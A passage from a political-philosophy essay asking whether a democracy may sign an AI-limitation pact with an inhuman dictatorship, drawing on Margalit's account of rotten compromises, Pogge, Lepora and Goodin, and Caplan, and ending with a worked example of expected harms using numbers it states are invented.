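The test does not cover every dictatorship. Margalit (2009) took questions about Iran in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, a talk on the book. He declined to call Iran's government inhuman, though he thought it might be becoming so. Whether China's government is inhuman is also debatable, and the strongest evidence that it is comes from the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. North Korea is a clearer case. The discussion below assumes, for the sake of argument, that the partner's government is inhuman.

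### Munich and Yalta

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia where most people were ethnic Germans. Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, argues that the agreement was rotten because Hitler signed it, not because of its terms. He imagines Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of the Weimar Republic, making the same demand on the ground that the Sudeten Germans had a right to self-determination. Rathenau might have been mistaken, but he would have been making a moral argument. Margalit finds nothing shameful in Neville Chamberlain's wish for peace, and he considers trusting Hitler a blunder rather than a sin. In his view, Chamberlain's moral failure was not seeing that Nazism rejected the idea of a shared humanity, on which Margalit thinks morality depends.

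Stalin had killed far more people than Hitler by the time Churchill allied Britain with him in 1941. Margalit defends the alliance because communism, however cruel, still promised something to humanity as a whole. The philosopher John Gray, reviewing Margalit's book in The New York Review of Books, replies that Lenin had already excluded whole classes of people from moral concern, but he also thinks Churchill chose correctly. If both are right about the alliance and Gray is right about Lenin, a democracy may sometimes cooperate even with a radically evil government, so the partner's identity alone cannot settle whether to cooperate.

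Margalit condemns the Yalta agreement of February 1945 for its content. It accepted Stalin's rule over Eastern Europe and led British and American forces to send more than two million people back to the Soviet Union, many of them to prison or death. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that the returns were necessary to get Allied prisoners home safely and stay on good terms with Moscow. Margalit found no evidence that refusing would have ended the alliance. According to *Let's not make a deal*, a review in The National by the political theorist David Runciman, Margalit thinks Eden deceived himself into believing he could do business with Stalin because Stalin was prudent. American officials negotiating over AI could make a similar mistake by dropping a demand for whistleblower protection before finding out whether Beijing would walk away over it.

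### Maintaining a regime or leaving it in place

By the time of Yalta, Soviet troops already held Poland, and Gray points out that the Allies could have done nothing about it. Margalit calls the agreement rotten anyway, because it legitimated Soviet rule. On this reading, an agreement can "maintain" a regime without prolonging it.

Margalit's discussion of American slavery suggests another reading. The Constitution of 1787 protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required the return of those who escaped to another state. In the lectures, he asks whether the framers could believe in good faith that the union would help to end slavery rather than sustain it, which is a question about consequences.

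A pact that only limits AI training probably avoids the objection based on Yalta, where the Allies accepted Stalin's control of other countries. Such a pact has no terms about who should govern China. It leaves the Chinese regime in place, as SALT I left the Soviet one. A promise of non-interference, like the one in the Basic Principles of 1972, would come closer to accepting the regime's rule.

If consequences are what count, the pact fails, because we have supposed that it makes the regime more secure. The definition sets no minimum, so even a tiny increase in security seems enough to rule out the pact. Margalit agrees that signing a treaty with a government, or even negotiating with it, confers some legitimacy. A review in Commonweal argues that if that legitimacy helps to maintain the regime, his test forbids every agreement with an inhuman government, including the wartime alliance he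 defends. The reviewer suggests that the rule may be to make no agreements with such regimes unless doing so helps to fight worse ones.

Margalit admits in the lectures that "come what may" overstates the duty of governments to avoid rotten compromises. They may accept one if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. A runaway AI system could kill everyone without cruelty or humiliation, so this exception, read literally, would not help the minister. But Margalit was writing about wars and regimes, and it would be strange if human survival did not count in a theory based on shared humanity.

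Margalit came closest to this problem in 2009, when someone asked him about deals with inhuman regimes that have nuclear weapons. He said his answer "may be yes" if the weapons amounted to coercion, but otherwise "you don't make a deal." He admitted he had no general answer. The AI case is harder to classify because the democracy's own companies are part of the danger, so neither government is simply coercing the other.

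Margalit also limits how long people may have to wait for a better life. He calls this the "desert generation" test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. By this test, slaves in 1787 should have had a real prospect of freedom within a generation. Margalit wants to stop governments from sacrificing living people for their descendants. A survival pact protects people who are already alive, including the prisoners, so it fits that purpose even if its halt on AI has no end date.

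The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whose book Starr reviews alongside Margalit's, find the one-generation limit arbitrary. They generally favor compromises that improve on the status quo, though they would reject one that blocked a better agreement later. Starr thinks their view gives politicians too little sense that some bargains are forbidden. He has a point about negotiators, who may trade away the prisoners first if they think everything is negotiable. That is a good reason to be wary of such agreements, but it does not show that refusing them is always right.

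### People who never agreed

The philosopher Thomas Pogge objects to the rules that let a dictator sign at all. *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (Pogge 2006) names four privileges in the international order, over borrowing, treaties, arms and resources. Whoever holds power in a country can sell its oil, borrow in its name and bind it by treaty, whether or not its people had any say.

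Pogge compares a gang that seizes a country with one that seizes a warehouse. Someone who buys the warehouse's goods from the gang does not become their rightful owner, but someone who buys the country's oil does. In *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right* (2007), he says that granting a group this power to transfer ownership is "much more than mere acquiescence" in its control. One result, as Finnin summarizes it in *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis*, is that the right to sell resources and borrow money gives strongmen a reason to attempt a coup.

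If Pogge is right, the minister cannot treat the dictator's signature as evidence that his people agreed, and has to justify the terms to them. This is easier for an AI limit than for an oil sale, which can take wealth from citizens and give it to their rulers. An AI limit protects citizens from dangerous projects, whether run by their own rulers or by foreigners. A permanent seat on the pact's council is more like oil money, because it benefits whoever holds power. Under the MIRI draft, a later democratic government could at least withdraw with a year's notice.

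Pogge's argument does not show that the pact is void. Treating it as void would be bad for the citizens, because a dictatorship that could not make binding promises about AI would be more dangerous to everyone, starting with the people who live near its laboratories.

### Contributing to a wrong

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a more precise way to judge the minister. They argue that an act is complicit only if it contributes, or at least could contribute, to someone else's wrongdoing. Associating with a wrongdoer may be distasteful, but it is not complicity if it does nothing to help him do wrong. When someone contributes, the blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters, whether the contributor acted knowingly and freely, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

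One of their main examples is the refugee camps in eastern Zaire in 1994. People responsible for the Rwandan genocide controlled the camps and took some of the aid, so doctors who fed and treated refugees were also helping the killers regroup. The doctors did not share the killers' purpose, and leaving would have harmed the refugees. Some aid organizations stayed and others left.

By this standard, exchanging warnings about escaped AI systems is only dealing with a wrongdoer. Giving the security ministry equipment that it uses to find dissidents contributes to the wrong, and a minister who expects that use contributes knowingly. A summit is harder to classify. If it deters a general from attempting a coup, as Malis and Smith's theory predicts, it helps the regime keep jailing people, although it does not help with any particular arrest.

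Lepora and Goodin do not think complicity always makes an action wrong overall. The minister may be right to sign and still owe something to the people it harms. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) allows for this by distinguishing rotten compromises from "dirty" ones, which politicians ought to make despite the moral wrong involved. The minister might, for example, owe it to the lawyer to keep trying to get her released.

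### The dissident's own interest

A runaway AI system would kill the prisoners too, as the foreign minister pointed out. So the lawyer, her colleague abroad and others working for a freer government have a reason to want the pact, even if it makes their work harder.

The Iranians interviewed before the 2015 nuclear deal wanted it even when they expected it to bring them no new freedom. Sakharov supported détente, although he thought lasting security also required openness.

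But people can have a reason to want the pact without having agreed to it. The pact makes everyone safer, while a stronger regime mainly harms its own citizens, especially its critics. Margalit says that people may choose to sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody may impose that sacrifice on them. The minister could at least ask exiles and prisoners' families before he signs. Their interest in survival also justifies only the parts of the pact that make them safer, which would not include a state dinner.

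The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to doubt that survival should always come first. In his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that a totalitarian government that lasted indefinitely would itself be a global catastrophe, perhaps a worse one than extinction. The totalitarian governments of the last century lasted decades at most. Caplan thinks they ended or softened mainly because new leaders abandoned the old policies, and because the example of richer and freer countries undermined their rulers' faith. A government that used better technology to control its succession, and had no free countries left outside it, might never change.

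He also warns that people may make this disaster more likely by strengthening central power to prevent others. An AI pact that gave two governments control over everyone's computing would centralize power in this way, though far less than a world government would.

### A worked example

All the percentages in this example are invented. Suppose a pact cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 7 percent and raises the regime's chance of lasting from 80 percent to 82 percent. If *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be and *R* is how bad it would be for the regime to last, the pact removes 3 percent of *C* and adds 2 percent of *R*. Signing is worse only if

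0.02 × *R* > 0.03 × *C*, or *R* > 1.5 × *C*.

For a gain in legitimacy to justify not signing, the regime's survival would have to be more than one and a half times as bad as the catastrophe. China has roughly a sixth of the world's people, so if the catastrophe would strike everyone and the regime harms only its own citizens, its survival would have to be about nine times as bad for each citizen as the catastrophe would be for each person on earth.

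This calculation applies to a disaster the regime could survive. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the regime can last only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose that, with no catastrophe, its chance of lasting is 80 percent if it doesn't sign and 82 percent if it does. Signing then raises its overall chance of lasting from 72 percent (0.90 × 0.80) to about 76.3 percent (0.93 × 0.82). On these numbers, signing is worse than not signing if the regime's survival is more than about 0.7 times as bad as extinction. This lower threshold helps the critic less than it seems to, because more than half of the increase comes from cases where people live under the regime instead of dying. Most people living under dictatorships would surely count that as an improvement.

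How long the regime survives matters more than any of these adjustments. Suppose the world would recover from the disaster, and each generation under the regime is a twentieth as bad as the disaster. If the regime lasts one more generation, *R* is 0.05 × *C*, and signing is clearly better. If it lasts thirty generations, or about nine hundred years, the two options are equally good. If it lasts forever, the harm it does eventually exceeds that of any disaster from which people recover, and signing is worse.

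But extinction is permanent too, so the length of time no longer favors either side. The comparison then depends on how good or bad life under the regime would be. Even if it ruled the whole world forever, its survival would be more than 0.7 times as bad as extinction only if life under it were worth less than about 30 percent of life in freedom. For it to be worse than extinction, as Caplan fears it could be, people would have to be better off never having lived. That may be true of some prisoners in some camps, but it is hard to believe of a whole population. Still, a government with complete control and no rivals might treat people worse than any has so far.

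Lasting another generation is also very different from lasting forever. If only one in twenty regimes that lasted another generation became permanent, the pact would raise the chance of permanent rule by about 0.2 percentage points. Signing would then be worse than not signing only if permanent rule were more than about 14 times as bad as extinction. This leaves out the harm done by regimes that lasted for a while and then fell.

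Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. He admits these are guesses, but they suggest that a critic should look first at whether a pact leaves free countries independent. If the pact denied governments AI that could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot, it could even make permanent rule less likely, and Caplan's argument would then be a reason to sign.

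The example has so far compared signing with having no pact, but the minister could also hold out for terms that prevent the regime from gaining anything, at the risk of losing the pact. Suppose again that the regime could survive the disaster, and that its survival is 15 percent as bad as the disaster. Signing now is worth 3 percent of *C* minus 0.3 percent of *C*, or 2.7 percent. Holding out is worth the full 3 percent if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. He should therefore hold out only if he thinks the chance of losing the pact is below 10 percent, or some lower limit if the danger would grow while he waited.
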